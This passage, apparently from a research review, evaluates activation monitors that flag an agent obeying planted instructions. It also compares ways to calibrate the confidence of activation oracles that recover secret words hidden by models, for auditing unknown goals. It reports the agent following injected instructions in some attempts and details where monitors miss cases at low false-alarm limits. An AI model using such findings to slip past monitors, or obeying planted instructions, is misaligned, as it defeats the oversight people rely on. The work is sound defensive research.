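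In the test with planted instructions, an agent had up to ten attempts at each task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the task. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. At the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. At the threshold set for 10 percent, both monitors in the table caught 58 percent of these tasks but raised false alarms on 20 percent of tasks. This excess is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests that the test tasks differed from those used to set the threshold.

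In 31 of the 82 tasks, the agent obeyed the planted instruction in some attempts and not in others. A monitor that only detects a dangerous situation couldn't reliably tell these attempts apart.

The monitor with the highest AUROC doesn't always perform best at a fixed false-alarm limit. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained the monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10 percent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent limit it caught 81 percent of refusals instead of 78, with fewer false alarms. A version tuned for the 5 percent limit did worse than the original, so this kind of training doesn't reliably help.

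### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

An activation oracle's answer needs a confidence score before anyone can set a threshold on it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five ways to produce this score, using models that keep one of 20 words secret. It tests each method with 6,000 questions on each of four oracles.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The figures are for the Qwen3-8B oracle.

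| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all 20 candidate words | 65% | 0.078 | 0.940 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40% | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Probability of the written answer | 41% | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 41% | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| A number that the oracle writes | 41% | 0.582 | 0.516 |

The written number was useless for all four oracles. The one for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22 percent of its answers were right. The one for Qwen3.6-27B gave wrong answers higher numbers on average than right ones. It worked better to ask the oracle to choose between five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and read the probability of each, even though "very high" was almost always the most likely.

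Scoring a list of candidates gave the highest accuracy and AUROC for every oracle. Free answers often contained generic words such as "secret" or "password" instead of any of the 20 candidates. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still ranked first when the candidates were scored.

Without a list, agreement among sampled answers was the most dependable measure, as in Bauer and colleagues' consensus rule. But its calibration depends on how random the sampling is. More randomness makes the answers disagree more often, which lowers the confidence, while accuracy falls only a little (from 42 to 37 percent for the Qwen3-8B oracle over the settings tested). Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable level of randomness for the other words. With more labelled examples, rescaling the probability of a single written answer worked about as well and needed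 one answer instead of twenty.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates and no labelled examples, and the right setting for secret words may not suit questions about goals. The auditor can still use agreement or the answer's probability, neither of which needs labels, to decide which answers to check first. On the secret words, both measures ranked right answers above wrong ones at least 66 percent of the time for every oracle.
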